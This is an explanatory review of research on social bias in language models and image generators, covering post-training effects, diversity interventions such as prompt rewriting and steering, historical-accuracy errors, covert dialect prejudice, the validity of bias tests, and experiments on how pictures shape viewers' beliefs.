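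Ovalle and colleagues tested 16 versions of Pythia and Llama models on 90,000 prompts in which a named person is, or comes out as, one of 50 genders. A classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how much more often it judged portrayals negative for transgender, non-binary and other gender-diverse people than for people described simply as men, women, boys or girls.

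| Model | Before post-training | After example answers | After DPO alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 points | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Training on example answers and then on preferences, the usual sequence, widened the gap in three of the four models. In the largest model, most of the increase came from the example answers. Training on preferences alone (DPO) clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, hardly changed it in the smaller Llama model and more than doubled it in the larger one.

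The researchers also read continuations that had turned from neutral to negative. The most common themes were social rejection, hardship and sex. In one case, a model had described a bigender person's transition in ordinary terms, but its later continuation was about someone living a lie and afraid of losing their job. Some of these stories may be sympathetic, and a classifier for negative portrayals can't distinguish sympathy from contempt. But repeatedly portraying transgender people's lives as tragic stereotypes them, even when the portrayal is sympathetic.

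A second test used stereotypes from WinoQueer, the survey-based collection by Felkner and colleagues. It measured how often preference training had raised the probability of a stigmatising sentence more when it was about gender-diverse or queer people than when it was about cisgender people. The tuned models ranged from 50.7 to 91.5 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

The evidence that this bias came from the reference model is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the Llama models, the correlation between the reference model's preference for a stigmatising sentence and the tuned model's choice was at most 0.21, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation. It was 0.08 in the model that reached 91.5 percent. In Pythia the correlations were zero or negative. Bias inherited from the reference model is therefore at most part of the explanation, and the training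 data may have added more.

These are also old models, and newer training doesn't always have this effect. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tested the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on CrowS-Pairs, where 50 percent is neutral, and found that post-training neither removed the stereotypes nor made them much stronger. The overall score was 59.1 percent after training on example answers and 59.4 percent late in the final stage. The disability score rose from 69.2 to 70.8 percent, while the sexual orientation score stayed near 41 percent.

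### Why a gain may not spread

These results suggest that interventions are tailored to the prompts their developers had in mind. Finkley and colleagues chose animal stories partly because they expected companies to have overlooked them, while stories about doctors and flight attendants had drawn years of criticism. Training a model to write about female engineers may change how it writes about engineers without making the people in its other writing more varied.

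In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) show that correcting one bias may not correct others. They tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time (race, religion, gender or profession) in ten models, then measured all four. One method found the direction in a model's internal activity that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and removed it. Others edited the model or added an instruction to the prompt. The targeted bias sometimes fell, but other biases often grew. The result for religion is the least certain because it rests on 78 test items, so a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of almost 6 points. None of the methods added training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that adding data has the same side effects.

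Another, simpler explanation for the contrast between women at work and female animals is that the web may contain many stories about professional women and few about female bears. Models could then differ between the two settings without any intervention. OLMo 3 already leaned towards women at work before post-training, and nobody has identified an intervention that produced the later gain.

An easy test would be to give the animal prompt to the same four copies of OLMo 3 that Gadhia and colleagues used. If the odds of a female worker triple during post-training while the odds of a female bear stay the same, the gain is specific to people or to work. If both triple from very different starting points, the gain spread to animals, and the original text explains the contrast.

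To show that the choice of examples causes the narrowness, researchers would have to train copies of one model themselves. One copy would learn from biographies of professional women, another from the same number of examples spread across jobs, fables, weddings and family life, and a third from unrelated text. Researchers would then test all three on settings absent from the training examples. If only the second copy improved there, developers would need more variety in their examples more than they would need a larger number.

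## Image generators instructed to show more kinds of people

Outsiders can't easily tell why women became the majority in text about work. The intervention is often easier to identify in image generators, because some developers have announced that they diversify the people their generators depict, and researchers have published ways to steer what a model draws.

### Rewriting the user's prompt

In July 2022 OpenAI announced that its generator DALL·E 2 would show a wider range of people when a prompt such as "a firefighter" described someone without stating race or gender. This was separate from the reweighting that had undone the effects of its data filters. OpenAI didn't explain the method, but users soon worked it out by asking for a person holding a sign and ending the prompt before saying what was on the sign. Some of the signs read "black" or "female", evidently because the system had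 added those words to the end of the prompt.

OpenAI reported that after the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure doesn't measure how the pictures portrayed those people.

A prompt rewriter that aims for equal numbers of women and men can add "woman" to half of the prompts that don't specify gender and "man" to the other half. The generator then draws what it has learned to draw for a phrase such as "a woman firefighter". The rewriter controls the proportion of women and men, but the pose, clothes and setting still come mostly from the generator.

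Adding a word such as "woman" to a prompt works only if the generator follows it. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,831 scenes. For each scene, one prompt left an attribute such as gender open ("a mover helping with relocation"), one asked for the stereotype (a man), and one asked for its opposite (a woman). Alibaba's open generator Qwen-Image drew a man in every sampled picture of the mover, even when the prompt asked for a woman.

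Across all the scenes, Qwen-Image fulfilled 72 percent of requests that matched the stereotype and 48 percent of those that contradicted it. The gap was widest in scenes where all three pictures for the open prompt had shown the stereotype. In those scenes, it fulfilled 97 percent of requests for the stereotype and 54 percent of requests for the opposite, while another 31 percent of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype. If a rewriter asked for each version equally often in such scenes, about 64 percent of the pictures would show the stereotype and about 27 percent would show its opposite.

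These scenes are harder than ordinary prompts because the researchers kept only those in which Qwen-Image already tended to produce the stereotype. But the pattern also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which they did not use to select the scenes. Its gap reached 59 points in the scenes where its own default was strongest.

Dai and colleagues also asked a language model to rewrite the open prompts so that the pictures would be less stereotypical. A second use of the same language model rated each picture's bias from 0 to 5 and checked whether it still showed the requested scene. The researchers combined the two:

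score = 100 × average of ( scene × (1 − bias / 5) )

"Scene" is 1 if the picture shows the requested scene and 0 otherwise. Rewriting lowered the average bias from 3.39 to 3.01, but more pictures failed to show the requested scene, and the combined score fell from 27.4 to 26.6. When the researchers told the rewriter which stereotype the prompt tended to produce, the score rose to 36.0. An independent judging model also found less bias after these informed rewrites but no significant gain in the combined score, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the difference between informed and uninformed rewriting suggests why rewriting is easiest for stereotypes developers already know about.

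### Steering the generator towards set proportions

Researchers can also leave the user's words alone and change how the generator responds to them. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, do this by training a model towards a reference population, which can be any set of people with the desired proportions. Their measure compares the generated pictures with that population:

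MPR = max over questions c of | average of c in generated pictures − average of c in the reference |

The measure compares generated images with a reference population on a set of questions about who is in the picture, such as whether the person is a young woman. Its value is the largest difference on any question, so it can catch problems with combinations of traits. Suppose the reference population is a quarter young women, a quarter older women, a quarter young men and a quarter older men. A generator that draws only young women and older men, in equal numbers, matches that population on gender and on age, but half of its people are young women, twice the target.

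To train the model, the researchers generate pictures, find the question with the largest difference, and adjust a small set of added numbers to reduce that difference. Progress on race could undo earlier progress on gender, so they keep penalising the differences they found before. Another penalty keeps the new pictures similar to those the original model would have produced.

On prompts for occupations such as chef and nurse, an older method that steered only gender cut the gender difference from 1.18 to 0.27, where zero is a perfect match. It cut the combined difference across gender, age and race only from 1.89 to 1.32. The new method cut the gender difference to 0.08 and the combined difference to 0.25, and its pictures fitted the prompts almost as well as before. All of these figures rely on a program that guesses people's gender, age and race from their appearance.

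*FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a generator's internal activity without retraining it. The method uses pairs of prompts that describe the same occupation but different groups to learn a direction in that activity that leads from one group to the other. It adds this direction at a few layers during the early steps of generation, when the main features of the picture are forming. An operator sets each group's share of the images by choosing how often to apply its direction.

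FairFlow's fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. In FLUX.1-dev, a widely used open generator, steering raised the score for gender from 0.084 to 0.600, equivalent to the rarer gender rising from about 4 to 30 percent of the people pictured. The score for race rose from 0.164 to 0.489. Steering slightly reduced picture quality and, in a speed test on Stable Diffusion 3, added less than a tenth of a second per picture.

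One of the experiments suggests that methods that work only on text are limited, because a neutral prompt may not stay neutral inside the generator. In Stable Diffusion 3, the prompt and the picture influence each other during generation. Even when a prompt didn't mention a group, the model's internal representation of the prompt soon drifted towards the stereotyped version.

| Method | What the developer supplies | What changes | What stays the same |
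|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Words such as "woman" | The prompt that reaches the generator | The generator |
| MPR training | A reference population | Numbers added to the generator | The user's prompt |
| FairFlow | A learned direction for each group | Internal activity while the picture forms | The prompt and the trained model |

Both steering studies measure which groups appear and how well the pictures fit the prompts, but not whether the additional women and people of colour have the same roles, expressions or surroundings as everyone else.

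### Gemini and the cost to historical accuracy

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate images of racially diverse people, including as German soldiers in 1943. Google apologised and paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for prompts that clearly should not show a range.

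Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They built 756 test cases, each naming a historical event, a role in it, and the racial or gender groups that took part. They used a language model to propose the events and work out the answers from Wikipedia. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and judged about 93 percent of the answers correct.

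The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and an older Stable Diffusion model to draw the participants, with and without an instruction to diversify them. A face-recognition program then sorted the faces into seven racial groups and two genders. For race, accuracy is the share of the seven groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. If everyone at an event was white and the picture also shows Black and East Asian people, five of the seven groups are right, so accuracy is 71 percent. The excess is the number of groups wrongly included divided by seven, which is 29 percent in this example.

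The table shows the results for DALL·E 3. The instruction said that people of any gender or race could have the role.

| Prompt | Accuracy on race | Excess of racial groups | Accuracy on gender | Excess of genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| Diversity instruction | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Diversity instruction with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

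The instruction lowered accuracy on race by 8.5 points, so the average picture had errors on about 0.6 more racial groups. But DALL·E 3 made many errors even without the instruction, drawing about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture. Some of that surplus may come from the face program or from DALL·E 3's prompt rewriting.

The paper's headline figure, a 182 percent increase in divergence from the true level of diversity, makes the effect sound larger than it is. The figure is inflated because it averages relative increases of 50 and 63 percent for race with increases of about 300 percent for gender, where the starting value was close to zero. The paper also reports identical gender results for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion under a second diversity instruction, which is probably a copying error.

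The last row of the table has the most useful result for developers. When a language model first looked up who had taken part in the event and added those facts to the prompt, DALL·E 3 was more accurate than with no instruction. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of this method, because the answers and the retrieved facts both came from Wikipedia. But it suggests that Gemini's problem was applying a diversity rule without regard to context, and that rewriting prompts can also make pictures more accurate.

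### New defaults in place of old ones

An instruction can also remove a difference between groups by making the pictures for every group alike. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, found signs of this in pictures of objects. They asked five generators for eight kinds of everyday object, using prompts such as "car for women" or "laptop for elderly", and told the generators not to draw people. There were ten prompts per object, and each generator made 20 pictures per prompt, for a total of 8,000. A language model that can process images then recorded eight attributes of each picture, including colour and style.

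They measured disparity between groups and concentration within them. Disparity is 0 if cars for women and cars for men have the same mix of colours, and 1 if they have no colour in common. Concentration uses entropy, the measure of variety from the audit of 41 occupations:

concentration = average over attributes of ( 1 − entropy / highest possible entropy )

Concentration is 1 if all 20 pictures match and 0 if every option is equally common. Suppose a generator draws 20 pink cars for women and 20 black cars for men. Disparity and concentration in colour are then both 1. If an instruction makes all 40 cars grey, disparity falls to 0 but concentration stays at 1. If the instruction gives both groups the same even mix of colours, both measures fall to 0.

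Without such an instruction, some results were extremely uniform. Flux.2 Pro drew only rose gold laptops for women, and OpenAI's GPT Image-1 drew only chocolate-brown teddy bears for Black people. When prompted for a "cup for women", Flux.2 Pro and Google's Imagen 4 produced menstrual cups. The paper reports that all 20 pictures matched in 26.6 percent of cases, but it counts each attribute as a separate case, and some attributes, such as whether the object has writing on it, would often match even without a stereotype.

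The researchers then added "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts for cars and sofas and repeated the test on three generators. They used pairs of groups whose results had differed strongly, such as men and women.

| Generator | Change in disparity between groups | Change in concentration within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Flux.2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

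All three generators drew objects that differed less between groups. Flux.2 Pro also produced more variety within each group, while GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image settled on new fixed designs, which Choi and colleagues call homogenisation. For example, GPT Image-1's pictures of cars for men and for women had been clearly distinct but became nearly identical.

The evidence that disparity fell is stronger than the evidence for homogenisation, because the changes in concentration were not statistically significant overall. Just replacing "for" with "designed for" reduced disparity by 10.6 percent, almost as much as asking for "a wide range of styles", which reduced it by 11.6 percent.

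The audit covers objects made for a group, not pictures of the group's members, so it can't show that an instruction to avoid stereotypes makes generated women look alike. But it does show that a developer who only compares results for women and men could be misled into counting the 40 grey cars as a complete success.

### Details that the rewriter adds

Many commercial systems rewrite prompts for reasons other than diversity, mainly to add detail to short requests. The added details can contain stereotypes too. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, collected the rewritten prompts from DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They began with 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and added versions that named a place and were written in a language spoken there, for a total of 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

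The researchers compared each rewritten prompt with the rewritten version of an English prompt on the same subject that named no place. Prompts about the United States stayed closest to that baseline in all three systems, so the systems' default is roughly American. Some difference from the baseline is appropriate, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The researchers therefore also checked whether the rewriters added the same few words regardless of the subject.

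For Finland they often added "snow", "pine" and "birch", even to prompts about advertising or politics. They added pyramids and sphinxes for Egypt, and sombreros and mariachi bands for Mexico. The problem also affected rich Western countries. Switzerland was among the worst cases, and most of its rewritten prompts contained at least one of its ten most distinctive words, such as "alps" or "chalet".

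To test whether rewriting prompts affected the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave original and rewritten prompts to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts themselves. The rewritten prompts produced pictures with more national clichés, including kangaroos for Australia and cobblestones and pubs for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the generators drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts, though rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This is good evidence that the rewriter caused some of the stereotyping, but the main experiment covered only four English-speaking contexts and used rewritten prompts from one system. A smaller test on Switzerland supported the same conclusion.

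More detail may also have mixed effects on pictures of disabled people. In *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion XL, which has few safeguards, with DALL·E 3, whose developer says it varies the people shown when a prompt doesn't specify their group. They asked both models for "a person with a disability" and used CLIP to compare the results with pictures of people who were blind, deaf or had impaired mobility. Both models' results were most similar to the pictures of people with impaired mobility, many of whom used wheelchairs. This tendency was weaker in DALL·E 3, which therefore portrayed disability somewhat more broadly.

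An automatic program and human judges gave different results on which image generator portrayed people with depression, anxiety or bipolar disorder more negatively. The program rated the overall mood as negative in 99 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 88 percent of DALL·E 3's. But three people who compared about 30 pairs of pictures chose DALL·E 3's as the more negative in 66 of 93 judgements. Tian and colleagues think the program relied too much on faces and missed the dark rooms and isolated figures that DALL·E 3 tended to draw.

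The paper suggests that stronger efforts to diversify the people shown may amplify stereotypes by adding exaggerated details. The study can't establish this, because Stable Diffusion XL and DALL·E 3 differ in far more than their safeguards, and only one of the three judges individually showed a statistically significant preference. The paper also argues that DALL·E 3 widened the gap between mental disorders and other disabilities, but its own measurements indicate that the gap narrowed. The human judges chose the mental disorder as more negative in 96 percent of comparisons for Stable Diffusion XL and 85 percent for DALL·E 3.

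### Present in the picture, but in the same role

Even when most of the people in a generated picture belong to an under-represented group, the picture can still show them in only one role. In December 2025, The Guardian's *Google’s AI Nano Banana Pro accused of generating racialised ‘white saviour’ visuals* reported that Google's newest image generator was repeatedly given the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa". All but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some of the pictures for prompts about aid also carried the logos of large charities that were not involved in making them.

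The "white saviour" stereotype shows white outsiders rescuing passive Africans. Aid organisations' photographs spread it long before image generators did. IBT's *Why AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images need to be stopped*, an article from a British media charity, describes stock image sites that sell AI-generated pictures of foreign doctors bringing modern medicine and volunteers hugging grateful African children.

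If a picture shows one white volunteer and six Black children, 86 percent of the people are Black. An instruction to include more Black people could add more Black children and leave the volunteer white. To change the stereotype, a prompt rewriter would have to ask for a Black volunteer, and the generator would have to follow the request. The original prompt didn't specify the volunteer's race, so the error lies in how the generator assigned the roles.

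Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, tested how image generators assign roles. Each of their 140 prompts described an event involving two people from different groups, without specifying who did what. Because every prompt called for both groups, the test mainly measures how groups are portrayed rather than how often they appear. Four commercial generators from OpenAI and Google assigned roles in line with the stereotype in 26 percent of photographs, 36 percent of storyboards and 44 percent of four-panel comics.

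The increase may occur because comics usually make clear who has which role, which photographs can leave unclear, rather than because comics make generators more biased. In English comics, the generators followed the stereotype in about 42 percent of cases and reversed it almost as often, in about 41 percent. In Korean comics, the figures were 46 and 34 percent.

Yet even when the roles were equal, the explanations for characters' behavior could be unequal. A truck driver who failed to help someone was drawn as a confused or incompetent man, while an optometrist's failure to help was explained by a busy schedule. Some comics also rejected a stereotype in the narration but still showed it in the drawings. Park and colleagues describe these as examples and don't report how common they were, but the examples show why a developer would have to check what characters do and why, as well as count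 them.

### Who should appear when the user hasn't said

Rewriters and steering methods both need a target share for each group, and people disagree about what it should be. For software developers, the target could be one woman for every four men, to match the American workforce, or equal numbers of women and men.

The best argument for parity is that pictures of software developers don't have to match the current workforce, and generators that copy it into millions of pictures present the results of past exclusion as normal. Parity is also easy to check. For race, though, it is arbitrary, because it depends on how someone divides people into groups. The face program that Wan and colleagues used has seven racial categories, three of them Asian, so equal shares would make 43 percent of the people Asian. Merging those three categories into one would lower the figure to 20 percent.

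Supporters of a census match can point to public statistics that the developer didn't invent. A city health department may reasonably want the pictures in a leaflet to resemble the city's residents. But someone still has to choose which population to match. Jung and colleagues list national labour statistics, the World Bank and the United Nations among the possible sources, and these would give very different results. A generator that matched the world's population would draw mostly Asian people for a user in Norway, while one that matched occupational statistics would preserve the gap among software developers.

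Historical accuracy matters most in images of real events. Viewers draw conclusions from these images about who took part, and a false image can hurt the people it includes. Showing Black people as German soldiers in 1943 gives them a role in a regime that persecuted them. A picture of the founders of the United States as a diverse group hides the fact that women and Black people were excluded from power.

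Accurate images don't always show white men. Women programmed ENIAC, an early American computer, but when Jung and colleagues asked an early version of Stable Diffusion for a picture of an ENIAC programmer, it mostly drew men. A method that steered the model to gender parity still showed too few women. A prompt for "a doctor", however, has no correct answer, so accuracy can't be used to decide what the doctor should look like.

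Others would leave the decision to the user, who knows what the picture is for and can't correct an edit that the system hides. This is a strong argument for following explicit requests, but a user who types "a doctor" hasn't made a request about gender, and if the prompt is left alone, the generator's training determines the result. In the scenes that Dai and colleagues selected, when the prompt left the attribute open, 52 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype and 5 percent showed its opposite. The generator also failed more often when users asked for the opposite. Following both kinds of request equally well would therefore require a better generator. More training pictures of women movers might help, although the study didn't test this.

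In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites AI-generated pictures that changed the race or sex of historical figures as an example of the problem. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into contracts and to ask vendors for documentation, such as model cards and acceptable use policies.

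The order supports historical accuracy and, to some extent, following the user's request. It sets no target for the mix of people shown when a user asks for "a doctor", and its requirements apply to language models that the government buys, not to image generators. But many image products use a language model to rewrite prompts, so the order's principles could affect them indirectly. Supporters can reasonably object to hidden prompt edits like those that produced Gemini's soldiers. Critics can reply that any default favours somebody, and that the order treats a developer's deliberate choices as ideological but not the defaults a model learns from the web.

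These views conflict less if developers apply them to different prompts. A system could follow whatever the user specifies, check the facts for real events, and choose between parity and a population figure only for other prompts. Jung and colleagues' method allows a different reference population for each prompt. Developers could also show users the rewritten prompt and let them edit it. The three systems that Urman and colleagues tested return rewritten prompts to programmers, but their ordinary web pages typically don't display them.

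## How the choice of test changes the answer, and what portrayals do to people

A developer who changes which people a model shows, or how it shows them, has to test whether the change helped, and the answer depends on the test. For example, a model may associate a group with praise when the prompt names the group, but with insults when the prompt only hints at it.

### Naming a group and hinting at it

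In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 language models for prejudice against speakers of African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They gave each model tweets in the dialect or in standard American English, without mentioning race. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy". They then compared how likely each model was to describe the writer of each version with adjectives such as "lazy" and "intelligent".

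The adjectives came from surveys of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The older models GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked the dialect most strongly to five adjectives that included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among Americans' top five for Black people in 1933 and 1951. The contrast was sharpest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Their strongest associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", when a prompt asked about African Americans by name, but all negative when it contained only the dialect.

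To see what human feedback contributes, the study compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which was trained without it. The table gives the average rating of each model's strongest adjectives, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Model | Prompt names the group | Prompt uses only the dialect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, without human feedback | 0.22 | −1.15 |
| GPT-3.5, with human feedback | 1.05 | −1.03 |

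The gap grew from 1.37 to 2.08 points because the associations with the named group improved while those with the dialect hardly changed. An auditor who tested only by naming the group would have thought most of the problem was gone. The two models may differ in other ways, so human feedback may not explain the whole improvement.

Larger models predicted text in the dialect better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers. A model can therefore get better at processing a group's language without portraying the group better. But the models in each family were trained on the same data, so the comparison doesn't show what adding text in the dialect would do.

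The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 percent of those who used standard English. In murder trials, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 percent of dialect users and 22.8 percent of standard English users. No court decides cases this way, but the defendants differed only in their tweets. Tests with Appalachian English and with garbled text suggested that the models weren't simply reacting to nonstandard writing.

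Hofmann and colleagues suspect that overt racism fades in training because developers know to filter it out. Common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Adding such examples is an obvious remedy, but the researchers didn't test it.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) tested two newer open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with prompts taken from Wikipedia on subjects such as race and religion. The models refused more often when users said they were Black. They almost never refused when the instruction was in African American English, but their answers were then more negative, especially about politics and religion. In the earlier study, by contrast, naming the group made the associations more favourable. In both studies, a test that only named the group would have missed how the models respond to its dialect.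 The newer result rests on one short instruction per dialect, which the researchers wrote with help from a language model, so the casual tone of the instruction may explain part of the effect.

### Passing one test and failing another

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, and it did well on all of them. For example, when a question didn't contain enough information to answer, 98 percent of GPT-4's responses noted this instead of giving an answer based on a stereotype.

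They then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words with groups. In their version, a model receives a shuffled list of words and labels each one with one of two groups. For school subjects, the score is:

score = share of science words labelled "boy" + share of humanities words labelled "girl" − 1

The score is 1 if every label fits the stereotype, 0 if the labels lean neither way and −1 if every label contradicts it. In one response, GPT-4 labelled five of seven science subjects "boy" and five of seven humanities subjects "girl", so it scored 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", so it scored 1.

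Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes, and also on 19 of 21 in a second test, which asked for decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead each of two workshops. It tended to give Julia the one on weddings and Ben the one on management.

The bias was weaker in decisions than in word labels, probably in part because the labelling test exaggerates bias. It forces a choice for every word, so a model with a slight preference for "boy" could give that label to all seven science subjects. A high score therefore shows a consistent preference, but not necessarily a strong one. Associations with the colours black and white may also affect the labels. The decision test is closer to ordinary use, since a model that gives Julia the wedding workshop would probably write a similar story about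 her.

*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the labelling test on newer models, using 15 of the stereotypes, and compared the models' ordinary answers with those they gave after reasoning through intermediate steps.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 (OpenAI) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
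| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 (Meta) | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most convincing because it compares the same model with reasoning on and off, while OpenAI's two scores come from different models. Reasoning weakened well-known stereotypes the most, such as those linking Black people with guilt and women with family. It didn't weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative tone that "cause" gets from phrases like "cause damage".

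One explanation is that some reasoning models detect a familiar stereotype and correct their answer. If so, a low score may not carry over to stories, where stereotypes are harder to detect than in a list of words.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used a similar test on medical subjects and found an average score of 0.38. DeepSeek-Chat (0.47) and GPT-4o (0.45) scored about twice as high as the tiny Qwen3-0.6B (0.22). None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

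### What a valid test would need

A test is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, divide measurement into two steps, defining what counts as harm and then finding something measurable that matches that definition.

A 2021 critique by Blodgett and colleagues questioned the reliability of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, partly because some items contain no meaningful stereotype. Suppose one sentence says that Norwegians eat salmon and its pair says that Hungarians do. A model that rates the first as more likely has learned something about diets, but the test would count this as stereotyping. The CrowS-Pairs team now advises against using it. Small changes in scores on either test therefore mean little. This affects the work of Parihar and colleagues, who used StereoSet to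 judge swapped sentences, and the evidence that post-training left OLMo 2's stereotypes in place, which comes from CrowS-Pairs.

Hosseini and colleagues' own measure shows how the second step can go wrong. They collected harmful and harmless sentences about 13 groups and calculated each model's perplexity on them, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. They then divided each sentence's perplexity by its toxicity rating, from 1 to 5, to give more weight to harmful sentences. The safety score is the proportion of pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher result.

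Suppose a harmless sentence has a perplexity of 30 and a rating of 1, while a harmful one has a perplexity of 40 and a rating of 4. The harmful sentence is less likely under the model, as it should be. But dividing perplexity by rating gives 30 for the harmless sentence and 10 for the harmful one, so the pair counts against the model. All 24 models scored below 0.5 for every group, even though the harmful sentences were less likely on average in every model family, so much of the apparent danger may come from the formula.

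Practitioners have noticed such problems. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms*, a 2024 study, describes interviews with 12 people who measured these harms in language model products. Eleven doubted the validity of published measures, and 11 said the measures didn't fit their product closely enough. A company may learn little about its customer service chatbot from a general dataset, for instance. Half the interviewees also worried that public tests were already in models' training data, and some wrote their own tests.

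Some participants said their colleagues thought modern models were so unlikely to demean anyone that measuring this wasn't worthwhile. The dialect results suggest why those colleagues may be wrong. The sample is small, and confidentiality agreements kept some participants from answering every question.

A test of whether more representation has reduced harm would have to report how often a group appears separately from how it is portrayed. It would use prompts like those real users write, including some that only hint at a group, and people who know the group would check a sample of the scores. It would also need evidence that the portrayals it penalises are harmful, and the evidence needed depends on the kind of harm.

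### Whether the harm is the portrayal or its effect

The interview study defines representational harm by the portrayal itself, so the harm is done as soon as the system produces the portrayal. The taxonomy based on speech act theory instead defines the harm by the portrayal's effect on social hierarchies.

The best argument for the first view is that an insult wrongs its target even if nobody believes it. A Black user who receives a demeaning picture of Black people doesn't have to prove that it changed anyone's mind. Developers can also apply this view before release, without waiting years to measure social effects. But it doesn't help them much in deciding which portrayals matter most.

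The second view can rank portrayals by their effects on people's beliefs, behaviour and status, but those effects depend on the audience and are hard to trace to one system. On this view, a degrading picture could count as harmless if viewers were already so prejudiced that it made no difference. A broader version would also count the distress of the people portrayed, which would bring the two views closer.

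The two views can lead to different judgments about a rise in group share. In the hypothetical engineering pictures, women's share rises, but most of the women still smile while a man does the work. On the first view, erasure has decreased but demeaning pictures have become more common, and someone has to decide which matters more. On the second view, the judgment depends on what viewers learn. They may conclude that many engineers are women, that female engineers don't do the real work, or both.

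### Experiments on viewers

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues had 423 Americans search Google for pictures of occupations, news text about occupations, or, in a control group, unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

Ratings by people who had searched for pictures were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group. The effect was larger for some occupations, such as "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 among people who had searched for text and −0.62 among those who had searched for pictures. Three days later, only the picture group still showed a stronger automatic association between men and science than the control group, a result the researchers consider only suggestive.

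This is good evidence that pictures can strengthen beliefs about who does a job, though the average effect was small. The pictures came from a search engine, not a generator, and the researchers recorded the gender of the people shown but not what they were doing.

*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) describes four experiments that used generated faces. Participants answered questions about each of six pictures and then estimated a percentage. Other people made the same estimate without seeing any pictures.

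| Subject | Uniform pictures | Varied pictures | What participants estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefs, dietitians or journalists | All white | One person from each of six racial groups | Share who are white |
| Accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors | All men | Half women | Share who are men |
| Middle Eastern men | All bearded | Varied facial hair | Share with beards |
| Middle Eastern women | All with head coverings | Half without | Share who wear head coverings |

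The varied pictures reduced bias in all four experiments compared with seeing no pictures. The uniform ones increased it in every experiment except the one on race. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

Bias here means a higher estimate, not necessarily a less accurate one. A set with one white person in six is not a realistic sample of American dietitians either. Participants had also just described each person's race, gender, beard or head covering, which may have made the pictures more influential than they would be on a web page. They gave their estimates immediately, so the effect may not last.

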